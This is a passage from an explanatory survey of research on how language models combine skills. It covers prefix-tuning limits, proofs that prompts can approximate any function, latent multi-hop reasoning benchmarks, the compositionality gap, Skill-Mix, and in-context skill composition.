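The prefix can push a layer's output in a fixed direction, and only the strength of the push depends on the input. The next layer receives the altered output, so its attention pattern can change, though less freely than retraining the weights would allow.

Petrov and colleagues used tiny transformers to test what this means for skills. They trained one model to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. Another model learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) with nothing in the input to indicate which was required, so it performed one more or less at random. A prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

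With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also combine tasks it had only been trained on separately. It sorted the numbers and added 1 to each with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each number occurs. A small change to the weights of a similar model raised accuracy on the counting task to 92%. A prefix with as many adjustable values as the weight change scored 0%, so a lack of adjustable values did not cause the failure.

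The success with sorting and adding does not clearly contradict Ramesh and colleagues' finding that models trained on single skills do not combine them. An optimization algorithm fitted the prefix to the combined task, which is a form of training. The combination was also easy, because adding 1 before sorting gives the same result as adding it afterwards. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach completely new ones, though they acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems.

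Evidence from large models complicates this conclusion. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can change attention patterns in large models considerably, especially when the prefix is long. That is compatible with the proof, which fixes only the ratios within one layer and lets a prefix take most of the attention. A more serious problem is that one of the theory's predictions appears to have failed. Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model could not translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt, but Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang using a grammar and translated sentences in its prompt. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), summarizes later work that found the translated sentences helped the model more than the grammar did. Translation into Kalamang may count as an existing skill that needed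 only new vocabulary, but then the theory gives little guidance on which tasks are new.

### Proofs that a prompt can reach any function

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. Petrov recounts that this proof came from a failed attempt to strengthen the negative result by finding two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts.

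The construction resembles a map of temperature readings. Imagine a function that gives the temperature at every point on a globe. The prefix lists many places **p**₁, **p**₂, … along with the temperature *f*(**p**ₖ) at each, and the input **x** is a location. The head gives more attention to places near **x** and returns the weighted average of their temperatures:

output = Σₖ exp(λ **x**·**p**ₖ) *f*(**p**ₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ **x**·**p**ₖ)

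The product **x**·**p**ₖ is largest when the two points coincide, and a larger λ concentrates the attention on the nearest places. With enough places and a large enough λ, the error becomes arbitrarily small. This is consistent with the 2023 proof, because the input's tokens only have to attend to the right places in the prefix, without changing how they attend to one another.

The theorem applies to a model whose weights Petrov and colleagues chose by hand, and to inputs on a sphere of at least eight dimensions. For *m* dimensions and an error of ε, their bound on the prefix length grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14*m* + 4*m*²). With eight dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. Petrov notes that a shorter prefix may be enough. The main construction needs *T* + 2 attention layers to handle sequences of *T* inputs, so a model of fixed depth can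 handle only sequences up to a certain length. The prefix consists of vectors, and the thesis only sketches how words might replace them.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces the prompt length required by substituting a special function in the network's first layer. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) use random, untrained weights instead of hand-built ones. They prove that a one-layer attention network with such weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. All the information about the function comes from the prompt, because an untrained network has no skills to select or combine. This kind of universality is therefore not evidence that a model has skills.

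In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a different kind of universality by constructing a single transformer that, given the right prompt, can compute any function that a computer program can compute. Prompting this transformer is therefore Turing-complete. The prompt for a given function works for inputs of any length, so it cannot simply list the answers.

The prompt in their proof is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. Five instructions are enough to flip a bit:

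1. If the cell holds 1, go to line 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step, and uses this record to work out the state of the tapes. A calculation that takes *t* steps on a standard theoretical computer needs at most on the order of *t* log *t* written steps. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without written steps, a transformer cannot even tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of ones.

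This theorem also relies on hand-built weights. It assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room for written steps, and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring token or tokens. Real models round their numbers, spread their attention across many tokens, and have a maximum text length.

Both theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Petrov considers his construction for general sequences highly unlikely to arise from pretraining on real data, and he leaves open whether trained models have the property in some other form. The property does not hold for all weights. As the 2023 paper points out, if a feed-forward part erases all the information that reaches it, no prefix can restore it.

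### Selecting a skill or running a program

These results allow two interpretations of what a prompt does. The first is that a prompt selects a skill that the model stored during training. The Bayesian account, the function vectors and the experiments on tiny transformers all fit this interpretation. If it is right, the number of tasks a prompt can get the model to do depends on which combinations of skills training has stored, and which skills it has made as easy to combine as sorting and adding 1.

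On the second reading, a prompt is a program that the model runs. Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs only seven kinds of instruction to perform an unlimited number of tasks. The prompt supplies the method, so whoever writes it must already know one. GPT-4 did better on the variant of the word chase when the prompt included handwritten steps, which fits this reading.

A single answer can involve both selecting stored skills and running a program. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, the list of labels worked like a short program, and at each written step attention seemed to select one stored function. A complete list of stored skills and stored combinations would cover everything a model can do if prompts only select from them, but it would leave out most of the model's tasks if the model can run programs. In that case, a better test would be how long and how unfamiliar a set of instructions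 the model can follow without a mistake.

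## Combining skills in one pass and in written steps

The number of skills a model can chain together depends heavily on whether it writes down its intermediate results. For example, a model asked "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" can write "John Lennon" and then recall whom he married. If it has to answer immediately, it must get from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono inside the network. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two linked facts.

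### Why the order of the layers matters

A transformer produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the text through the layers once, from first to last. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* why this can be an obstacle to combining facts. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about the song is in layer 10 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 20, the model can identify Lennon at layer 10 and then retrieve his wife's name at layer 20. If the two facts are the other way round, the pass has already gone through the layer that stores the marriage by the time the model identifies Lennon.

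Some skills have to work in either order. Answering "Who is the mother of Lennon's spouse?" requires looking up a marriage and then a parent, and "Who is the spouse of Lennon's mother?" reverses the order. To answer both in one pass, a network that stores facts in this way needs a second copy of one kind of fact. Longer chains need more copies. The simplest design that can apply any of twenty functions at any of five steps holds all twenty at five successive depths, which makes a hundred copies.

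A model that writes out its steps needs only one copy of each function, because every new token starts again at the first layer. This helps explain why, in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, models trained with written steps did much better on new chains than models trained to answer directly.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch to answer questions of two, three and four hops in a single pass, without written steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

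A looped transformer partly avoids this problem by running the text through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A fact the model finds too late to use in one loop is available in the next. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI researchers say they limited the looping so that people can still read the model's reasoning.

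### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates the number of steps a transformer of fixed size may write to the problems it can solve as the input gets longer.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
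| About log *n* | Little more: still only problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to *n* | Also any task for a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

A finite automaton can track five cups through a series of shuffles. Each shuffle is a function, and the final arrangement is their composition, so the task resembles the chains of Ramesh and colleagues, except that it can be any length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a number of written steps proportional to the number of shuffles is enough. Without written steps, no transformer of fixed size can track the cups through every possible number of shuffles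 unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a complexity class that contains it. Most computer scientists doubt that the two are equal.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a related proof about evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Under a similar assumption, a transformer of fixed depth cannot give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem if it writes out the derivation.

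These theorems assume that the network calculates with limited precision, and some of the results for written steps require particular variants of the transformer. As with the proofs about prompts, training may never produce the weights the theorems describe. The theorems also concern chains that grow without limit, so they do not rule out answering a question with two or twenty hops in one pass. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the limits matter for models with over a hundred layers. A loop that runs a fixed number of times adds depth but does not remove the limit.

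### The compositionality gap

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) measures how often language models know two facts but fail to combine them. Of the two-hop questions whose two parts a model can answer separately, the compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and gets 40 of those questions wrong, the gap is 40%. Larger models in the GPT-3 family knew more single facts, but their gap was no smaller. Press and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the model write out follow-up questions and answer them.

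A correct answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model combined two facts. "Imagine", John Lennon and Yoko Ono appear together in many texts, so a model asked who married the singer of "Imagine" could go straight from the song to Ono. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because it has seen her name near "United States", or because it guesses a country that is often the answer. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

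### Facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 sets of facts, each linking three names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts, wording each question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with the steps written out. They used the other 243 sets for testing.

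All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two models for which the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the right answer was no more probable than an answer taken from a different question.

If the order of the layers were the only problem, the models should have reached an accuracy of around 50%, because facts scattered at random through the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but it still failed. They suspect that the network represents Hay in one form when she is the answer to a question and in another when she is its subject. Writing "Hay" would convert the first form into the second.

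The models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions directly when both facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated sets of facts.

A 2025 revision of the paper includes an experiment on combining invented facts with real ones. The researchers trained Llama 3 on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created her favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. When it wrote only the answer, it got about 20% of these two-hop questions right, well above chance. Nadia does not exist, so the model cannot have seen her name near the answer. This is firm evidence that a language model can combine two separately learned facts in one pass, though it often failed to do so even when it knew both.

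### Computing the intermediate value or skipping it

A model that gives a correct two-hop answer may have computed the intermediate value or gone straight to the result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examines the network's internal activity to see which happened, using tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. Models sometimes worked out the author first, and sometimes reached the year with no detectable sign of the author.

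The geometry of the model's vectors predicted whether it would answer directly or compute an intermediate result first. Models tended to answer directly when adding one fixed vector to the input's vector led roughly to the answer's vector. Direct routes do not produce the multiplication that the capability explosion requires, because training has to create each route and each works for only one pair of skills. Only a model that computes the intermediate result, such as an author's name, can pass it on to whatever other skill the prompt calls for.

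*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes studies in which a network correctly identified the intermediate value (the linking person or thing), but its later layers often did not use it. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers who traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it contained both true two-hop circuits and shortcuts.

### How far newer models get in one pass

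In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published larger measurements on real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The two facts are unrelated, so a shortcut is unlikely. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

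For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, the scores come from prompts in which Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers carry no information, but without them Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. The extra tokens give the network more places to compute, but they do not let it write down an intermediate result and feed it back into the first layer. Ordinary prompts therefore underestimated what these models could do in a single pass. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning and had to discard any answers that included reasoning. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

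Recalling two facts side by side was much easier than using one to find the next. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element with that sum as its atomic number, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% and 36% on the same two tasks.

Putting the facts in the prompt also helps a great deal. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off, and reported detailed results for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. When these three models had to chain real facts from memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, even though they knew every fact involved. When the prompt instead stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, all three models got every two-hop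 question and at least 94% of three-hop questions right, but the best of them scored only 29% on six-hop questions.

Putting the facts in the prompt does not always make the task easy. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three models named a neighbour of a given point correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. Each point had about three neighbours, so a random guess at a point two connections away would be right about one time in seven.

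Smaller models may not have the ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to eight billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models were given three people's birth years and told which of these people each of three others shared a birth year with. They then had to give the birth year of one of the others. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and rewording the prompt did not help.

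The most recent model with published results is GPT-6 Astra, which uses looping. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Rohan Subramani (2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 puzzles, with at least 20 attempts at each. Several puzzles start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made these puzzles harder by describing the city less directly.

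| How the puzzle identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birthplace" instead of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. He suspects that looping explains the difference, since it gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact from the same layers. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and the test was informal and used a small set of puzzles.

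### How errors add up

When a model writes out its steps, its success on a long task depends mainly on how reliable each step is. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. On a five-step task, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the success rate from about 17% to 59%, so a prompt that makes each step somewhat more reliable can more than triple the success rate of the whole chain.

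The rule fits Greenblatt's results for written reasoning fairly well. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, so the rule predicts about 99% on chains of two to four. The model scored 96.8% with reasoning.

The product rule fails badly when a model answers in one pass. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 knew over 99% of the invented facts and 65% of the real ones, so the rule predicts that it would answer about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered 20%. The rule fails differently in Detkov and colleagues' results for Kimi, which had the facts in its prompt. Kimi's accuracy was 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. Under the rule, each extra hop would multiply accuracy by the same factor, but the factor fell from 0.82 to 0.72 to 0.50, as one would expect if the network were running out of layers.

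Even with written steps, the successes of different steps are only approximately independent. Suppose that every step succeeds in the easy half of tasks, and that each step succeeds 40% of the time in the hard half. The average step succeeds 70% of the time, so independence would predict that the model completes 17% of five-step tasks. It would actually complete 51%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half.

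Errors can also become more likely as the text grows. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, observe that models get worse with longer input even when they can solve each part separately. If a model's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points with each step, it gets all five steps right 32% of the time, compared with 59% if accuracy stayed at 90%. One response is to use a harness that splits the task into separate short prompts.

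Checking affects the success rate more than anything else. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes five steps correctly 17% of the time. Suppose a check catches four out of five wrong steps and never rejects a right one. If the model makes one new attempt after each caught error, the chance of getting a step right rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.868, and success over five steps rises to 49%. If it keeps trying until each step passes the check, success rises to 66%. With a reliable test of the final answer, the model can instead make ten independent attempts at the whole task, and at least one will be right 84% of the time. The gains are smaller if the model repeats the same mistake on each attempt.

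### "Faith and Fate"

The best-known case against composition in language models is *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023). They tested transformers on problems with many dependent steps, including multi-digit arithmetic and dynamic programming (solving a large problem by building up from smaller ones). Accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models matched parts of each problem to calculations seen in training and hadn't learned a general procedure. They also argued that errors compound, so performance must decline rapidly as tasks get longer.

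The argument about errors is correct if the error rate stays fixed and mistakes go uncorrected. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, and it would need 99.93% accuracy to succeed half the time. Both conditions have changed with later models. Reasoning models such as o1-preview have room to notice a mistake and go back. Steps have also become more reliable, as Opus 4.5's score of 96.8% on chains of up to four facts shows. Zhang and colleagues write that language models can now solve "superhuman tasks". *Faith and Fate* therefore described the models of its time well, but it did not find a fixed limit on task length.

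The argument about matching has held up better. Models still combine facts much more easily in one pass if the facts have appeared together, as one would expect if they rely on familiar pieces. But a strict version of the argument cannot be right, because Llama 3 answered questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen that no training text could have contained. Zhang and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* alongside work from 2026 as evidence that models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* adds that neither larger models nor reasoning models necessarily close the gap between knowing two facts and combining them.

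## Whether language models combine skills when asked

Besides chaining skills, as in a two-hop question, a model may have to use several in the same output, such as a short text about sewing that contains a metaphor and a valid argument. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect that larger models can handle larger sets of skills, including sets that never occurred together in training.

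### Skills and texts as a graph

Arora and Goyal describe language as a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line connects a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. For example, to understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they," understand "because" and know that demonstrations can turn violent.

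In the theory, a model shows that it understands a text by answering multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence. Its competence at a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. Its competence at a set of skills is the same share, taken over texts that require the whole set.

The argument assumes that every text requires the same number of skills, drawn at random. It also assumes that the model's errors on the questions rise and fall closely with its excess loss, which is the part of its next-word prediction error that perfect knowledge of the language would remove. Finally, it assumes that excess loss falls by roughly half when the model and its training data both become ten times larger, as measurements on earlier models suggest.

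Suppose each text requires eight skills and a model fails on 10% of texts. The failures might concentrate on texts that require certain skills, but because each of those texts also requires seven other randomly drawn skills, Arora and Goyal can put an upper limit on how many skills have a failure rate far above 10%.

If the model and its data are ten times larger, the model fails on 5% of texts. When these texts are joined at random in pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a failure, and each joined text supplies eight random pairs of skills. The limit that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends the limit to sets of four skills.

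The number of possible skill combinations soon exceeds what any training text could cover. There are about 416 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of these combinations must handle many that are missing from its training text.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The proof counts a pair of skills as used when the joined text requires both, even if each half requires only one, so the model never has to combine them. The theorem also concerns reading texts like those in training, whereas a user can prompt the model to write something that requires a very unusual mixture of skills. Finally, the theorem assumes that texts draw on skills at random, but legal contracts, for example, are full of conditional reasoning and contain almost no irony.

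### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a writing test. It uses 101 skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, from areas such as logic, rhetoric and reasoning about other people's beliefs. It also uses 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, gardening and dueling.

The tester draws *k* skills and one topic at random, gives the model a definition and an example of each skill, and asks for a text on the topic that shows all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. With fewer sentences than skills, at least one sentence has to show at least two. The tester then lets the model revise its answer.

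In one case, GPT-4 had to write about dueling using a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group) and self-serving bias. Its duelist called a fight a "dance with steel" and victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He claimed to be nimble because most duelists of his reputation are, and said that only an uneven battlefield could make him lose. The text was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it. Yu and colleagues took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question themselves.

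A second model grades the text, with one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The tested model writes three texts for each set of skills, and the best one counts. The score is therefore closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. These are the percentages of sets that earned full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Model and grading rule | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
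|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, no credit for a skill the text names | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4, same rule, 17 common skills removed | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

Comparing the three sizes of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) gives a rough check of the theory. Scores rose with size when the models had to combine two skills (5%, 22% and 28%), but were all close to zero for three. All of these models date from 2023, so the scores don't show what current models can do. They still matter because Yu and colleagues used them to argue that GPT-4 had not simply memorized its answers.

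### The counting argument

There are 79,208,745 ways to choose five skills from 101, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion possible requests. The training text is also enormous, so this number alone does not rule out memorization. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the requests already had a matching passage in the training text.

They used RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and left out the 17 most common skills. On average, each remaining skill occurred in at most 1.44% of passages and each topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection held at most 50 billion passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given topic and five given skills is

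0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the requests have a matching passage. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so even if it had memorized every matching passage, more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, the estimate drops to 0.1% and GPT-4's score to 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been new combinations.

The weak point is the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Suppose instead that all the skills are confined to the same 87% of passages. Pairs would be only 15% more common than under independence, but sets of five would be about 1.8 times as common. The estimate would rise from 7% to 12%, and memorization could account for all of GPT-4's success with five skills. The six-skill result is harder to explain by memorization, because the skills would have to be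 confined to about 41% of passages. Pairs would then be 2.4 times as common as expected, which the check on pairs should have revealed.

The estimate also grows in proportion to the size of the training text. If GPT-4 had trained on twice as much text as RedPajama contains, the five-skill estimate would be 14%, above GPT-4's score. The six-skill estimate would not reach GPT-4's score until the text was about 80 times as large as RedPajama. Each score comes from at most 100 sets of skills, so it represents a dozen successes or fewer. The six-skill result is good evidence that GPT-4 sometimes combined skills in new ways, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

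Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, object to any test that depends on combinations being new. They argue that as training text grows, models have seen more of the combinations that testers believe are unseen. They suggest showing a model all the data and asking it to write a program that generates that data.

In one task, four letters determine a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controls four of the cells. A model that recognizes this structure can write a short program with one rule for each value of each letter, which scores 100. Listing the grids for all 16 possible inputs scores 0. When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and the older GPT-4o scored 0. When each letter controlled four random cells, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10, the best of the 11 models tested, all of which date from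 2025 or earlier. In that version, o3-mini's programs made almost no errors but were nearly as long as a complete list. A model can therefore produce the right outputs without having found the parts that make them up.

### Grading by models

Skill-Mix scores also depend heavily on which model grades the answers. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 2% of three-skill sets when GPT-4 graded it, and on 47% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found that it also favoured other LLaMA-2 models, and that the GPT models showed a smaller bias of the same kind. After checking samples by hand, they judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader.

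People may not be much better graders than GPT-4. When five language researchers graded a small sample, their grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade. Whether a sentence contains a red herring is partly a matter of opinion, so it is harder to grade reliably than a task with one right answer, such as replacing digits.

### Training on combinations

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills by training on about 14,000 short texts. They split the 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 held-out skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and they kept only those with full marks. That left 4,077 texts showing one skill, 6,277 showing two and 3,603 showing three.

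They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and a seven-billion-weight model from the company Mistral, which means they trained these finished models further on a small set of examples. The models practised the held-out skills in the one-skill texts, but never in the texts that combined skills. The table gives the percentage of sets of held-out skills that earned full marks.

| Model | Fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
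|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Single skills | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | Up to three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 85 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| | Single skills | 97 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| | Up to three skills | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Training on single skills made LLaMA-2 much better at using one skill but barely better at combining three. It succeeded 87% of the time with one skill, which would predict 66% with three if its successes were independent, but it got only 5%. Ramesh and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models trained only on single functions. LLaMA-2 had already been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, which uses many skills together, so that exposure was not enough for this task. Mistral gained more from single-skill training, perhaps because it was already better at combining skills.

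Training models on texts that combine two or three skills made them better at combining held-out skills and at combining four or five skills at once. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. However, the gains on five skills were small for LLaMA-2, and the researchers note that all the skills are closely related.

Training on texts that showed more skills also helped more. A LLaMA-2 model trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills earned full marks on 1% of four-skill sets drawn from the whole list. It reached 11% when trained on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which showed three skills.

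GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so the models might have learned to produce text that GPT-4 rates highly. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade LLaMA-2 again on the whole list of skills. LLaMA-2's score for combining three skills rose from 7% to 57% after training, compared with a rise from 2% to 33% under GPT-4. Claude graded more leniently, but the score rose substantially under both graders.

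### A prompt that shows how to combine

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it cannot show what a prompt alone can do. In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept the weights fixed and designed a prompt that describes a few basic skills, works through examples that combine them, and then gives the problem.

One task is to take the last letter of each word in a list. The prompt describes two skills, putting words into a list and finding a word's last letter. It then gives a worked example for "apple, banana", naming the skill used at each step and ending with the answer "e a". The problem the model must then solve might contain ten or twelve words.

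With 12 words, ChatGPT got 72.5% right when the prompt showed ordinary step-by-step examples and 100% with the Skills-in-Context prompt. Chen and colleagues also report nearly perfect results on adding long numbers and on a dynamic programming task, picking numbers from a list for the highest sum without picking two neighbours. The prompts needed as few as two worked examples. The researchers say that describing the skills and explicitly referring to them in each step are both essential.

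Much of this success consists of repeating the same steps more times. A model that takes the last letters of 12 words uses the same two skills, in the same order, as the example with two words. This is an improvement, because models often fail as problems get longer, but it is not evidence that a model can combine skills in arrangements it has not been shown.

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, come closer to showing a model combine skills it already has. Compared with another step-by-step prompt, the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4% and ChatGPT's from 34.1% to 40.6%. About a quarter of the skills GPT-4 used were not in the prompt. In one problem, a triangle has sides of 13, 14 and 15, and a line that bisects one angle divides it in two. The model named the angle bisector theorem and used it to split the side of 14 into 6.5 and 7.5. It then named Heron's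 formula, which gives the whole triangle an area of 84, and calculated the area of the larger part as 84 × 7.5/14 = 45. The prompt mentioned neither the theorem nor the formula, so the model supplied both from its training and used them in the format the prompt had shown.

### When examples of single skills do harm

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained a result that seems to contradict this. They tested 12 open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. Arbitrary symbols indicate which simple tasks to perform. For instance, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

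The prompt contained examples of each simple task and of the combined task, in random order. Adding examples of the combined task raised accuracy, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%.

In their wrong answers, the models often performed only one of the two tasks, for example giving the opposites without swapping them. This happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of opposites. The models seemed to match the question to any example that looked similar, mainly by its symbols. When the researchers gave the combined examples and the question a symbol that the simple examples did not share, adding simple examples made little difference. In one Mistral model, attention patterns for simple and combined questions were also similar,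 so the model may not have distinguished between them.

This is to be expected if a prompt is evidence about which task to perform. Thirty examples that only give opposites are evidence that the whole task is to give opposites, and nothing in them suggests that this is one part of a larger task.

Writing out the intermediate result did not solve the problem. Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote the opposites, "Shrink Disrespect", and then only had to swap the two words. It swapped them but also took their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow".

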